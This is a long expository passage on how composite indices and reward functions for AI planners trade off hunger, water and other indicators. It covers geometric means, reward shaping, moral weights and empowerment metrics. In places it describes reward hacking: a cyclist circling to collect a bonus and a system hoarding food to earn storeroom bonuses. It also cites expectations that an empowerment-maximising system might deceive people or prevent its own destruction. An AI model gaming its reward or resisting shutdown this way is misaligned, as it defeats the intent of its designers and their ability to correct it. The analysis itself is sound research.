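Squaring the shortfalls makes feeding the thinner child worth nine times as much. This seems closer to what most people would want, since the thinnest children are in the most danger. The survey teams already weigh every child they visit, so collecting the data costs the authority nothing extra. But the result is harder to explain to a parliament than "600 fewer malnourished children", which is probably a large part of why agencies keep reporting rates.

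### Three ways to combine three scores

Suppose the district scores 0.9 on diet, 0.9 on clean water and 0.4 on malnutrition. The *arithmetic mean* adds the scores and divides by three. The *geometric mean* multiplies them and takes the cube root. The *minimum* is the lowest score. All three treat the indicators equally here, although people may disagree about whether they should.

| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
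|---|---|---|---|
| The district's score | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Gain if diet rises from 0.9 to 1.0 | 0.033 | 0.025 | 0 |
| Gain if malnutrition's score rises from 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.033 | 0.053 | 0.1 |

Under the arithmetic mean, a system scores highest by working on whichever indicator is cheapest to improve. If raising the diet score by 0.1 costs $10,000, the system will work on malnutrition only if the same improvement there costs less. Under the geometric mean, it would pay up to a little over $21,000 for that improvement in malnutrition. Under the minimum, it would pay any price, because nothing else raises the combined score.

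A rule is *compensatory* if a gain on one indicator can make up for a loss on another. With the arithmetic mean, raising the diet score to 1.0 makes up for a fall in the malnutrition score from 0.4 to 0.3, which in this district means 150 more malnourished children. The geometric mean is also compensatory, but the same gain in diet makes up for a fall only to 0.36, or 60 more children.

If the combined score is the lowest indicator score, a good diet score can't make up for malnutrition. But clean water could fall from 0.9 to 0.4 without changing the combined score, as long as another indicator was already at 0.4 or lower. A system that could save money by neglecting the water pumps and spend it on therapeutic food would then have an incentive to do so.

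These rules are points on a continuous range. Fleurbaey (2018), in *On Human Development Indicators*, gives a single formula that covers them, which for scores *a*, *b* and *c* amounts to

combined score = ((aᵖ + bᵖ + cᵖ) / 3)^(1/p)

When *p* is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0 it approaches the geometric mean, and as *p* falls towards minus infinity it approaches the minimum. Setting *p* to −1 would give the district 0.64. Varying *p* shows whether a conclusion depends on the rule. If one plan beats another at every value of *p* that anyone considers reasonable, people can choose between the plans without agreeing on *p*.

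Reinforcement learning researchers face the same choice when an agent has several objectives. In *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert describe agents that must reach a minimum level on a safety objective before they pursue anything else. The three researchers prefer a smooth curve that penalises a loss more than it rewards an equal gain. In a toy problem about carrying breakable bottles, an agent with such a curve found a solution faster than one with a fixed minimum. They warn that a sufficiently cautious agent with many objectives might never act, since almost any action makes at least one objective slightly worse. A commenter on the essay objected that an agent with a formula for combining objectives still has a single, more complicated objective. The commenter thought the real benefit was that people could inspect the separate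 scores and change the formula. The authority can get that benefit under any of the rules by publishing the three scores next to the combined one.

### The Human Development Index and its change of formula

Until 2010, the HDI was the arithmetic mean of a country's scores for health, education and income. UNDP then changed it to the geometric mean:

HDI = (health × education × income)^(1/3)

Benin's scores for 2023 were 0.628, 0.396 and 0.550, and their geometric mean gives an HDI of 0.515. The arithmetic mean would have been 0.525, so the change to a geometric mean lowers a country's HDI only a little if its scores are fairly even. The education score is still the arithmetic mean of the years of school that adults have completed and the years that children can expect. UNDP lets a high value for one fully offset a low value for the other because many developing countries have poorly schooled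 adults but are eager to get every child into school.

The Human Development Index (HDI) gets a lot of attention. The main finding of UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026) is that the global HDI rose by just 0.001 in 2025, compared with about 0.005 per year before 2020.

UNDP argued in 2010 that the arithmetic mean had treated health, education and income as perfect substitutes, and that its new formula, the geometric mean, would not let a change in any of them "go unnoticed". Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, shows that a change can go unnoticed when another score is 0. If a country scores 0.5 on health, 0.4 on education and 0 on income, raising its health score to 0.8 leaves the geometric mean at 0, while the arithmetic mean rises from 0.3 to 0.4.

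If the floor is the starting rate, the district's malnutrition score begins at 0, and the geometric mean stays at 0 however much diet and water improve. Negative scores are worse, because further deterioration can raise the mean. Suppose diet scores 0.9 while water and malnutrition have both deteriorated to −0.2. The two minus signs cancel, and the geometric mean is 0.33. If both deteriorated further, to −0.5, it would rise to 0.61. The geometric mean therefore needs a floor so low that no district will reach it, which rules out a simple progress score measured from the starting rate.

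Even a floor that no country reaches can cause problems. Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, calculated how much extra income would keep a country's HDI unchanged if life expectancy fell by one year. The amount was about $9,000 per person per year in the richest countries and $0.51 in Zimbabwe, the poorest country in the data. A policy that shortened the average Zimbabwean life by a year and raised annual income by 52 cents per person would therefore have raised the country's HDI.

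This is largely due to the income floor. Zimbabwe's income was $176 per person and UNDP's floor at the time was $163, so Zimbabwe's income score was about 0.01. When one score is that close to zero, a small increase in it has a large effect on the geometric mean. With a floor of $100, the income score would have been about 0.08 and Zimbabwe's HDI would have nearly doubled from 0.14, without any change in how Zimbabweans lived. But a year of life would still have been worth less than $4 in the index, so lowering the floor would not have answered Ravallion's objection.

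Anand objects more generally that, under the geometric mean, an extra year of life expectancy adds less to the HDI of a country with low income and little schooling than it would if the country were richer and better educated. Anand thinks this violates the principle that everyone has an equal claim to life, and wants UNDP to return to the arithmetic mean. Fleurbaey defends the new formula, arguing that most people would rather live an extra year in comfort than in poverty, so that year can reasonably add more to a richer country's score. For Fleurbaey, how urgently the world should help each country is a separate question, and the answer should give more weight to countries with low scores. UNDP publishes the scores but no such measure of urgency, and Fleurbaey thinks readers confuse the two.

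I find that a good defence of a table of countries, but it depends heavily on the missing calculation.

An aid planner rewarded on the plain sum of several districts' scores would have a reason to save lives in the better-off ones. Fleurbaey calls the equivalent sum for countries "a very unappealing objective", but a programmer would probably write it first.

The change of formula hardly affected the order of countries, with a rank correlation of 0.999 between the two versions (1 would mean identical rankings). The choice of mean matters far more for a system that searches for the easiest way to raise its score, because what such a system does depends on the formula's trade-offs. The same formula may not give both good trade-offs and good rankings. *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution* compares the HDI with a rival family of indices and finds that the rivals have more sensible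 trade-offs but the HDI gives more sensible rankings.

### Counting each household's deprivations

The HDI combines national averages, so it can't show whether the people with short lives also have little schooling. The district's three scores have the same limitation. The averages would be the same whether clean water is missing in the homes where children are malnourished or in different ones.

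Alkire and Foster's method starts from individual households instead. It uses two cutoffs. One decides whether a household is deprived on each indicator, and the other decides how many deprivations make it poor. UNDP's Multidimensional Poverty Index applies the method to ten indicators. Two on health and two on education have a weight of 1/6 each, and six on living standards, such as electricity and drinking water, have a weight of 1/18 each. A household is poor if the weights of its deprivations add up to at least 1/3. The index is then

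poverty = H × A

where H is the share of people who are poor and A is the average share of deprivations that poor people suffer. Multiplying by A means that the index improves when a poor household gains something, even if it remains poor. With H alone, a system would get no credit for that.

UNDP illustrates the calculation with four invented households:

| Household | People | Weighted deprivations | Poor? |
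|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 22.2% | No |
| 2 | 7 | 72.2% | Yes |
| 3 | 5 | 38.9% | Yes |
| 4 | 4 | 50.0% | Yes |

Sixteen of the 20 people are poor, so H is 0.80. On average they suffer 56.3% of the weighted deprivations, so the index is 0.80 × 0.563 = 0.450.

The second cutoff brings back the problem of the child just below the line. Households 2 and 3 both lack electricity and clean water. If a programme provides both to household 2, the index falls from 0.450 to 0.411. If it provides them to household 3, that household drops below the cutoff, so its remaining deprivations, including an undernourished member, stop counting and the index falls to 0.353. A system scored on this index would therefore help the five people in household 3 before the seven in household 2, who are much worse off. Household 1 is already below the cutoff, so the index doesn't count the death of a child there.

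It is hard to count poor people without some cutoff, and governments want that count. Xinhua's *Global human development progress hits historic low* (2026) reports that the number of people in multidimensional poverty has risen for the first time since measurement began in 2010. But an AI system's reward doesn't have to be a headcount. For the reward, the authority could lower the second cutoff until a single deprivation meets it, so that every deprivation counts, and keep the official cutoff for its public reports.

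### Scoring against what people expected

Both of these indices require the same indicators everywhere. *Goal attainment scaling*, which Thomas Kiresuk and Robert Sherman introduced in 1968 to evaluate community mental health programmes, lets each patient or village have different goals. Before the work starts, the people involved describe five possible outcomes for each goal. The expected outcome scores 0, somewhat better and much better outcomes score +1 and +2, and somewhat worse and much worse outcomes score −1 and −2.

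For malnutrition, the authority might write that a rate of 12% to 16% after a year is the expected outcome, 8% to 12% is somewhat better, and anything below 8% is much better. A rate of 16% to 20% would be somewhat worse than expected, and anything higher would be much worse. The district's 14% would score 0.

Kiresuk and Sherman combine the goals with the formula

T = 50 + 10 × Σwx / √((1 − ρ)Σw² + ρ(Σw)²)

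*x* is the score on each goal, *w* is its weight, Σ means a sum over all the goals, and ρ is the typical correlation between goals, set at 0.3. The square root adjusts for the number of goals and their weights. If scores on each goal average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation is right, T averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10. This puts a village with two goals and a village with six on the same scale.

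Suppose that diet and clean water each scored +1 (somewhat better than expected), malnutrition scored 0, and all three weights are 1. The sum of the scores is 2, the square root is 2.19, and T is 59.1. If the authority had set a more ambitious expected range of 8% to 12% for malnutrition, the same 14% rate would have scored −1 and T would have been 54.6. The score therefore measures results relative to expectations, so a supplier who helps to write the expectations can raise its score by setting them low.

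The formula is also compensatory. Because it adds the goals up, a high score on one can offset a low score on another. Its five levels are separated by four thresholds, and differences between thresholds don't change the score. Rates of 12.1% and 15.9% both score 0, for example, although the difference is 380 children. The method suits a therapist and a patient agreeing on what success would look like, but it is much less suitable for comparing AI planners across districts unless an independent group sets the expectations for all of them.

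### Return on flourishing

Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, want to judge AI systems by something much broader than hunger, namely whether people's lives go well. They divide flourishing into physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being, and combine the six with a weighted sum:

F = ω₁ × physical + ω₂ × emotional + … + ω₆ × planetary

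The weights ω add up to 1 and represent a society's priorities. The *return on flourishing* of a project is its change in F divided by its cost. For AI systems that currently maximise profit, engagement or output, which they write as Π, they propose maximising

R = αΠ + βF

with β approaching 1 as advanced AI makes goods abundant.

The paper also proposes safeguards against trading one dimension for another. A project should go ahead only if its return is positive, no important dimension falls below an agreed threshold, and no group suffers an unacceptable loss. The result should also hold up under other weights and assumptions, and the project should do at least as well as the feasible alternatives. In an invented example, a company uses AI to redesign 2,000 jobs. Output rises by 15% and errors fall by 12%, but the workers lose autonomy, financial security and meaning in their work. Ruan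 and colleagues would send that project back for redesign.

The paper's published sum can rise even when a project pushes one dimension below the agreed threshold. Suppose that all six dimensions start at 0.6 with equal weights, the threshold is 0.5, and a project raises financial well-being to 0.9 while lowering emotional well-being to 0.5 and relational well-being to 0.45. F rises from 0.600 to 0.608, so the return on flourishing, R, is positive. A committee following the paper's safeguards would reject the project because relational well-being is below the threshold, but a system trained to maximise R would pursue it because R does not include the safeguards.

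A geometric mean would help somewhat, since it would fall from 0.600 to 0.594 in this example. The paper describes a benchmark of AI models that uses one so that strength in one area can't hide weakness in another. But if financial well-being rose to 1.0 instead of 0.9, the geometric mean would rise. Only a separate condition on each dimension rules out such trades entirely.

The formulas have other problems. The paper starts with a sum over people, in which worse-off people can count for more, but its "expanded form" is a sum over dimensions and omits those weights. In R, the effect of β depends on the units. If Π is profit in dollars and F lies between 0 and 1, profit will far outweigh flourishing even when β is 1, unless α is tiny. Smith and colleagues list this calibration problem as unsolved. The return on flourishing, like other ratios, doesn't reflect a project's scale. A $10,000 project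 that raises F by 0.02 has twice the return of a $100,000 project that raises it by 0.10, so the measure would steer a funder who can choose only one towards the smaller benefit.

Ruan and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They have not calibrated the weights or tested the framework in the field, and they say it isn't ready to operate on its own as an AI reward function. The framework seems sensible as a checklist for people deciding whether to approve a project. Its value there comes mostly from the safeguards rather than the summed score.

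### Credit for steps along the way

All of these scores describe results, which arrive once a year in the district. An AI system learning in a simulation of the district may likewise take hundreds of actions before the simulated year ends and it receives a reward. It then has little indication of which actions helped, so designers often add bonuses for intermediate steps, which is called *reward shaping*.

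Careless bonuses can change what the system learns to do. Suppose the final reward is the malnutrition score, which is at most 1, and the designer adds 0.3 for every month the clinics' storerooms are full. A system that fills the storerooms and never hands anything out earns 3.6 over the year, more than it could earn by eliminating malnutrition. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist with a bonus for moving towards a goal and no penalty for moving away. It learned to ride in circles, collecting the bonus on every lap.

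Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a form of bonus that avoids this, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). The designer gives every state of the world a number Φ, its *potential*, which is a guess at how promising that state is. Each time the system moves from one state to the next, it receives

bonus = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

where γ, the discount factor, is a number up to 1 that says how much a reward is worth if it comes one step later. Over three steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

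(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) = γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀

The potentials in the middle cancel, however many steps there are. If the designer sets the potential at the end of the year to zero, only −Φ₀ remains, which depends only on where the system started. The bonuses therefore shift the total reward of every policy (a rule for choosing actions) by the same amount, so the policy that was best without them is still best with them.

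In the simulated district, the potential could be 0.3 times the share of clinics with full storerooms. With γ equal to 1, filling every storeroom gives the system a one-time bonus of 0.3. The system loses this bonus as the food goes out, or at the end of the year if the food is still there, so hoarding gains nothing overall. The bonus is still useful because it arrives early, which encourages the system to try stocking clinics long before it has discovered that stocked clinics lead to healthier children.

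Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that if a bonus for moving between states does not have this form, there is some task in which it makes the wrong policy look best. A designer who knows the task well might succeed with another kind of bonus, but can't rely on it in general.

The theorem guarantees that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, so any faults in the original reward remain. If the malnutrition score favours children just below the line, the best policy with shaping will favour them too. The guarantee also covers only the best possible policy. Real training may stop before reaching it, and a misleading potential can slow learning or leave the system with a worse policy. Finally, the early bonuses cancel out only if they are later deducted from the system's reward. A supplier who receives milestone payments for stocking clinics could leave in June and keep the money, so a contract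 modelled on this formula would need a clause for recovering the payments.

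## Choosing the weights when people disagree

The combining rules above treated diet, water and malnutrition as equally important. Equal weights may seem neutral, but they are a choice like any other, and a different choice can change which project comes out ahead. Suppose the health authority can afford only one of two projects and scores them on malnutrition and clean water. More mobile clinics would raise the malnutrition score by 0.20 and the water score by 0.05. New wells would raise them by 0.08 and 0.25. A weighted sum of the gains gives:

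| Weight on malnutrition | Weight on water | Clinics | Wells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.165 |
| 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.144 | 0.144 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.170 | 0.114 |

The clinics score higher if the weight on malnutrition is above 0.625, and the wells score higher below it. Two officials who agree on every fact about both projects could still choose differently because they weight malnutrition differently, so collecting more data on children's growth or water quality would not settle the matter.

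A weight also means little without the floor and target used to calculate each score. If the authority changed the malnutrition target from 5% to 10% and kept the floor at 20%, every gain on malnutrition would count for 1.5 times as much. With a weight of 0.6 on malnutrition, the wells score higher under the old target, 0.148 to 0.140, but the clinics score higher under the new one, 0.200 to 0.172. An official who wanted the clinics could therefore get them chosen by changing the target, without mentioning the weights.

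### Weights that health agencies and charities use

The best-known weights are those used in the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which the World Bank introduced in 1993. One DALY is a year of healthy life lost to death or illness. Every illness has a *disability weight* between 0, for full health, and 1, for a state as bad as being dead. If 100 children each spend 73 days with an illness whose weight is 0.2, together they lose 100 × 0.2 × 73/365 = 4 years of healthy life.

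*Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)* (Turner, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the source of these weights has changed. A panel of public health experts assigned the first set. In 1996 a small group of health professionals produced another by comparing the value of extending healthy people's lives with that of extending disabled people's lives. That exercise drew heavy criticism, and since 2010 researchers have surveyed the general public instead. Respondents read about two imaginary people and say which one is healthier. The more respondents agree, the further apart the two conditions are on the scale. Respondents also compare programmes that save lives with programmes that prevent disease, and researchers use those answers to place the weights between 0 and 1.

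The descriptions contain at most 35 words, according to *The global epidemiology and health burden of the autism spectrum*, so a weight can depend heavily on a few words. *Headache disorders and the Global Burden of Disease study* reports a weight of 0.441 for migraine and 0.037 for tension-type headache, a twelvefold difference. The migraine description mentions nausea and "great difficulty in daily activities", while the tension-type description mentions a moderate headache and "difficulty". The paper expresses doubt that such descriptions capture how the conditions affect people.

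Other critics object to the word "healthier". A blind person may be in excellent health, so blindness gets a low weight even where it stops people from earning a living. In *Escaping the metric-driven governance trap in global health*, Abdi, Bashir and colleagues (2026) argue that policymakers receive a contested value judgement presented as fact. They point to a household survey in a poor part of Cape Town (Neethling, Jelsma and colleagues, 2016) that produced weights significantly different from the global ones. They also cite a study of Indian hospitals in which the choice of weights changed the cost-effectiveness ranking of treatments.

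One argument for a single global set of weights is that respondents to the 2010 surveys gave similar answers in countries as different as Bangladesh and the United States. But they agreed about which of two people is healthier, and people who agree on that can still disagree about whom to help first. Ministries use the weights to help make that second decision.

Researchers who study happiness ask people how satisfied they are with their lives, from 0 to 10, rather than asking them to compare illnesses. They estimate how much the answers change with income, illness or bereavement. One point on this scale for one person for one year is a *WELLBY*, a well-being-adjusted life year. Happier Lives Institute's *Estimating moral weights* (2020) uses this unit to compare doubling a person's consumption for a year with preventing the death of a child under five.

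The weights then come from how people's lives go, which is an advantage over asking about hypothetical cases. However, people adapt to hardship, and Turner and colleagues cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's observation that paraplegia becomes less distressing over time than outsiders expect. A family used to hunger might similarly report a fairly satisfying life, and feeding it would then appear to achieve little. To value saving a child's life, researchers also need to know the point on the scale at which living is no better than not living, and they cannot infer it from answers about satisfaction. If a child would live 60 more years at a satisfaction of 5, saving that child is worth 300 WELLBYs if the point is 0, and 60 if it is 4.

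GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, sets its weights more directly. In its current list of *moral weights* (GiveWell, 2025), doubling one person's consumption for a year is worth 1. Preventing a newborn's death is worth 84, a five-year-old's 134, and a forty-year-old's 86. Preventing the loss of a year of healthy life to disability is worth 2.3.

In early 2019, when GiveWell based these weights mainly on its staff's personal values, a child's death counted for 48 and an adult's for 85. GiveWell then paid the research organisation IDinsight to survey poor people in Ghana and Kenya about their preferences. IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences as a case study in shifting power* reports a sample of 1,820. Respondents valued saving lives, especially young children's, more highly than the staff had, and GiveWell raised both weights to 100. It later surveyed about 70 of its largest donors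 and adjusted the weights by age.

About 38% of respondents chose saving children's lives over any amount of cash, up to $10 million, according to GiveWell's *IDinsight — Updated Beneficiary Preference Research and Pilots (2025)*. In 2025, IDinsight tried improved methods, including giving people time to think and checking that they understood. IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* reports that about a quarter of its Kenyan sample still refused every number of cash transfers.

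Some of the respondents who refused to trade off a child's life against other benefits may have wanted to avoid seeming callous. But if they meant it, they put an infinite weight on a child's life, and a single infinite answer makes the average infinite. The median stays finite as long as fewer than half refuse, but it ignores how strongly the refusers feel. GiveWell has to choose between such ways of handling the refusals, and the choice has a large effect on the weights. GiveWell is unusually frank about this and calls its own approach unsatisfactory.

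Coefficient Giving puts 25% more weight on health relative to income than GiveWell does, according to its *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025). Suppose a feeding programme in the district would prevent ten deaths among children aged one to four, each worth 127 to GiveWell, and a cash programme at the same price would double consumption for 1,500 people for a year. The cash programme scores higher under GiveWell's weights, by 1,500 to 1,270. With 25% more weight on health, the feeding programme scores higher, at about 1,590.

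### Fitting weights to a person's answers

Most people can't say whether malnutrition deserves a weight of 0.6 or 0.7, but they can often say which of two outcomes they would prefer. The third step of Shi and Knox's procedure for designing reward functions works from such answers. A program makes up two outcomes, A and B, and the respondent picks one. If the score is a weighted sum, preferring A means that

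w₁(a₁ − b₁) + w₂(a₂ − b₂) + … ≥ 0

where the *w*s are the weights and the *a*s and *b*s are the two outcomes' values on each indicator. All weights that break this inequality drop out. Geometrically, each answer makes a flat cut through the space of possible weights and discards everything on one side.

With two indicators, the weights add up to 1, so the space is just a line from 0 to 1 for the weight on malnutrition. An official in the district might answer three questions:

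1. A gain of 0.1 on malnutrition or 0.1 on water? The official picks malnutrition, so its weight is above 0.5.
2. A gain of 0.1 on malnutrition or 0.3 on water? These tie at a weight of 0.75. The official picks water, so the weight is below 0.75.
3. A gain of 0.3 on malnutrition or 0.5 on water? These tie at 0.625. The official picks malnutrition, so the weight is between 0.625 and 0.75.

Each question splits the remaining interval in half, so ten answers would narrow it to about a thousandth of its original width. With *n* indicators and an error tolerance of ε, the number of questions grows roughly as n × log(n/ε), which is close to the best any method can do. The program can achieve this because it generates hypothetical outcomes. If it had to use real projects, it might not find a pair that divides the remaining space near the middle.

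Three answers are enough to choose the clinics, which score highest at any malnutrition weight above 0.625. The clinics score 0.12 more than the wells on malnutrition and 0.20 less on water, which is the same ratio as in the third question. In answering that question, the official was in effect choosing between the clinics and the wells, and could have done so without weights. Fitting weights is worthwhile when an AI system has to make thousands of similar choices that nobody has time to review.

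The method assumes that the score is linear in the indicators. An official who cares more about water when wells are scarce than when they are plentiful has no single weight for it. Shi and Knox handle this by transforming the indicator, for instance by using the logarithm of the water score. This also works for an official who scores by geometric mean, since the logarithm of a geometric mean is a sum of logarithms. It doesn't work for one who looks only at the worst indicator.

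It also assumes one respondent who answers consistently. Suppose a nurse and a water engineer take turns answering, and the nurse would give malnutrition a weight of 0.8 while the engineer would give it 0.3. If the nurse goes first, the interval shrinks to 0.5–0.75, then 0.625–0.75, then 0.625–0.6875, and eventually converges to 2/3. If the engineer goes first, it converges to 1/3. The authority would build clinics in the first case and wells in the second.

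The output would not show the problem. Shi and Knox count it as an advantage that the answers can never conflict, because each question covers only weights that earlier answers have left open. For the same reason, the nurse and the engineer cannot contradict each other on the same question. An authority that used this method with a group should fit each member's weights separately and check how much they differ.

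### Why a group may have no ranking to fit

The group could instead vote on every question. With two indicators this works reasonably well. If a third member would give malnutrition a weight of 0.6, majority votes lead to 0.6, the middle of the three. With more indicators, majorities can go round in circles, as the Marquis de Condorcet noticed in 1785. Suppose three members rank clinics, wells and cash payments like this:

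| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Clinics | Wells | Cash |
| Engineer | Wells | Cash | Clinics |
| Mother | Cash | Clinics | Wells |

The group prefers clinics to wells, wells to cash, and cash to clinics, each by two votes to one. No set of scores can reproduce these preferences, because if clinics score higher than wells and wells score higher than cash, clinics must score higher than cash.

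In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble extends beyond majority voting. He considered rules that turn any set of people's rankings of three or more options into a consistent group ranking. He required that if everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking does too. He also required that how the group ranks two options, such as clinics and wells, depends only on how its members rank those two, and not on what they think of a third, such as cash. Arrow showed that the only rules that meet these conditions make one person a dictator, whose preferences always prevail.

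Arrow's theorem applies to rankings, which don't show how much people care. If the nurse gained 3 units of welfare from the clinics and the engineer lost 2, adding them up would favour the clinics. But welfare has no natural unit. If we measured the engineer's welfare in units half as large, the loss would be 4 and the sum would count against the clinics, yet the engineer would still make the same choices. People's choices therefore can't show the right way to weigh one person's welfare against another's.

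By convention, DALYs and WELLBYs count a healthy year, or a point of life satisfaction, the same for everyone. That seems a decent convention for a public agency, but it is another value judgement, and it comes before the choice of weights.

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, conclude from these results that a society's shared preferences can still form a *partial ordering*, which ranks some pairs of options and leaves others open. For example, everyone may rank A above both B and C but disagree on how to rank B against C. Korinek and Balwit call an AI system socially aligned if its choices never contradict this ordering. Where the ordering leaves a pair open, society may let the system's operator choose or settle the matter through politics. They expect larger groups to agree on less.

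To get more guidance from the ordering, they suggest accepting near-universal agreement instead of unanimity. This is sensible for broad principles such as saving lives, but riskier for a planner that compares many detailed options. If ten people rank ten plans, each starting at a different place in the same circular order, nine of them prefer each plan to the next one in the circle. A 90% rule would therefore produce the same kind of loop as the three votes above.

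### Reporting a range instead of a number

A score can respect a partial ordering if the authority calculates it for every weight that people consider acceptable. Suppose the nurse, the engineer and the mother eventually agree that malnutrition's weight should be between 0.4 and 0.7. The authority also scores cash payments, which would raise the malnutrition score by 0.11 and the water score by 0.15.

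| | Score at a weight of 0.4 | Score at a weight of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Clinics | 0.110 | 0.155 |
| Wells | 0.182 | 0.131 |
| Cash | 0.134 | 0.122 |

Each score changes along a straight line between the two columns, so a project that scores higher than another at both ends also scores higher everywhere between them. The wells score higher than cash at every acceptable weight, so the authority can drop cash without resolving the disagreement over weights. It could easily miss this if it looked only at the ranges, because the range for cash (0.122–0.134) overlaps the range for the wells (0.131–0.182). The clinics and the wells each score higher at one end, so the authority should report that the score doesn't determine which is better and leave the choice to people.

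A wider range of weights supports fewer conclusions. If the nurse insisted on allowing weights up to 0.9, cash would beat the wells at 0.9, by 0.114 to 0.097, and could no longer be dropped. Members now have to agree only on which weights are acceptable. That is probably easier than agreeing on exact weights, but one stubborn member can still block nearly every comparison by insisting on a wide range.

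Reinforcement learning also needs a single number as a reward. The authority could use the lowest score over the acceptable weights, which would favour the wells, whose lowest score is 0.131, but the group never chose to be that cautious. An option more faithful to the group's views is to train the system only on pairs where every acceptable weight gives the same answer, and have it refer the other pairs to a person.

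In a podcast recorded in June 2025, GiveWell's chief executive, Elie Hassenfeld, acknowledged that GiveWell's weights are not objectively true and that doubling the weight on income would make quite different programmes look promising. GiveWell therefore set a lower bar for programmes that raise incomes, roughly the bar that a donor who doubled that weight would use. It now funds some projects that are not good by its own weights but are good by another reasonable set.

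### Letting the public choose the goals

Aspen Digital, the technology programme of a US think tank, argues that benchmarks steer research money and prestige, so the public should have a say in what they measure before developers build their systems. It began with the Sustainable Development Goals, 17 aims that UN member states adopted in 2015. In a 2021 poll of 20,000 adults in 28 countries, ending hunger was among the top priorities, yet only 3.6% of the projects in a database of AI work on the goals addressed it.

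The best argument for this approach is that it can add indicators that developers left out, which no choice of weights would fix. An omitted indicator has a weight of zero, and the people affected may never find out. Aspen Digital also kept technology out of its questions so that people would describe what they needed instead of what they thought AI could do.

Combining the rankings of people who disagree also requires choosing weights. For Aspen Digital's *Feeding the Future* (2026), 115 people who work on food security ranked six kinds of challenge. Those working in the least developed regions ranked food production first and distribution last, while those working in the most developed regions ranked distribution second and production last. Because too many respondents worked in North America, Aspen Digital weighted the answers by the number of food-insecure people in each group of regions.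 That choice is reasonable, but 40 of the 115 respondents had named no region, and weighting every respondent equally would also have been defensible.

The top strategy overall was to "promote inclusive land governance". It ranked first among people working in the least developed regions and sixth among those working in the most developed. Aspen Digital's method favoured strategies that help with several challenges at once, and Aspen Digital acknowledges that this is probably why governance did so well. Drip irrigation, which helps mainly with production, had little chance of ranking high. Most respondents were professionals, and hungry people might have chosen differently.

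Aspen Digital's AI for Food Security Working Group is focusing on land governance in 2026 and aims to develop benchmarks for it. This will be hard because "inclusive land governance" is at least as abstract as "reduce hunger". The survey made the public's goal more specific but did not provide a way to check progress toward it.

### Scoring people's power to reach their own goals

A more radical answer is to stop scoring welfare. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) proposes that an AI system should increase people's power to achieve whatever they might want. If a mother wants schooling for her children and her neighbour wants a bigger herd, the system only has to make both of them more able to succeed, so nobody has to decide which goal matters more.

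The metric has several layers. For each person and each possible goal, *C* is the probability that the person reaches the goal, reduced if it takes a long time. A person's power, in bits, is then

I = log₂ (C₁² + C₂² + …)

with one term for each possible goal. Someone who can certainly reach any one of eight goals has log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The squares reward reliability: two certain goals give 1 bit, while four goals with a 50% chance each give 0. The power of a whole population is

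P = −log₂ (2^(−ξI₁) + 2^(−ξI₂) + …)

with one term for each person. The number ξ sets how much the measure favours the powerless. With ξ equal to 1, two people with 2 bits each give a *P* of 1, while one person with 1 bit and another with 3 give only 0.68. The full objective also combines *P* over future times and possible outcomes, with a preference for steady and predictable power.

This protects people at the bottom very strongly. If ξ is 1 and everyone starts with 1 bit, no gain to one other person can make up for taking someone's last bit. If ξ is 2, no gain to three others is enough. Heitzig and Potham also show, in simple models, that such a system would ask for confirmation before an irreversible step and would usually let people pause it. Malnutrition would count heavily without anyone assigning it a weight, because a child who dies or grows up in poor health can reach far fewer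 goals.

But weights still enter in two places. One is ξ, a judgement about how much one person's loss matters against another's gain. The other is the list of possible goals, since every goal on it counts equally. If the list has one entry for "my child is healthy" and eight for owning radios of different colours, a family that can have any of the radios but not a healthy child scores as having more power than a family that can have only the healthy child. Heitzig and Potham warn that a badly chosen list of goals could mislead the system, but they don't have a neutral way to write one.

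The population formula also assumes a fixed set of people. Each person adds a positive term inside the logarithm, so if a district updated its list every year, each birth would lower *P* and removing a child who had died would raise it. Heitzig and Potham expect problems of this kind in large populations. They also expect that the system might sometimes give people false beliefs about one another, or prevent its own destruction, when that raises measured power.

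They have analysed only small invented situations, and leave methods for realistic settings and tests with real people to later work. To choose between the clinics and the wells, the authority would need a model of what every family might want and how likely each family would be to get it. A survey of weights has faults, but it is much easier to carry out.

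## Collecting data that the scored system cannot falsify

A carefully weighted formula gives a worthless score if its data come from whoever gains by a high score. In the example district, the true malnutrition rate after a year is 14%, for a score of 40%. The health authority could end up recording a rate of 11%, and so a score of 60%, through any of three faults in the data:

- *False reports.* Clinic staff write down healthy weights for 300 malnourished children.
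- *Selective reports.* Every recorded weight is correct, but the survey teams visit only the villages near the main road. If 6,000 children live there and 11% of them are malnourished, while the rate among the other 4,000 is 18.5%, the district's rate is 14% and the survey's is 11%.
- *Interference with the instrument.* The teams go everywhere and write down what they see, but somebody has set the scales to read slightly heavy, which lifts 300 children over the line.

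The recorded rate is the same each time, so it doesn't show the cause, and a check for one fault can miss the others. Inspectors who reweighed some of the children would find the invented weights, but they would find the faulty scales only if they brought their own. To find the missing villages, they would need a list of every village, because reweighing covers only children already in the survey. None of these faults requires dishonesty, since nurses get tired and the springs in scales wear out.

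### Twenty dollars per child

Gavi, an international alliance that funds vaccination in poor countries, had this problem in the 2000s. It paid governments $20 for each additional child they reported as immunised, meaning the child had received three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough (DTP3).

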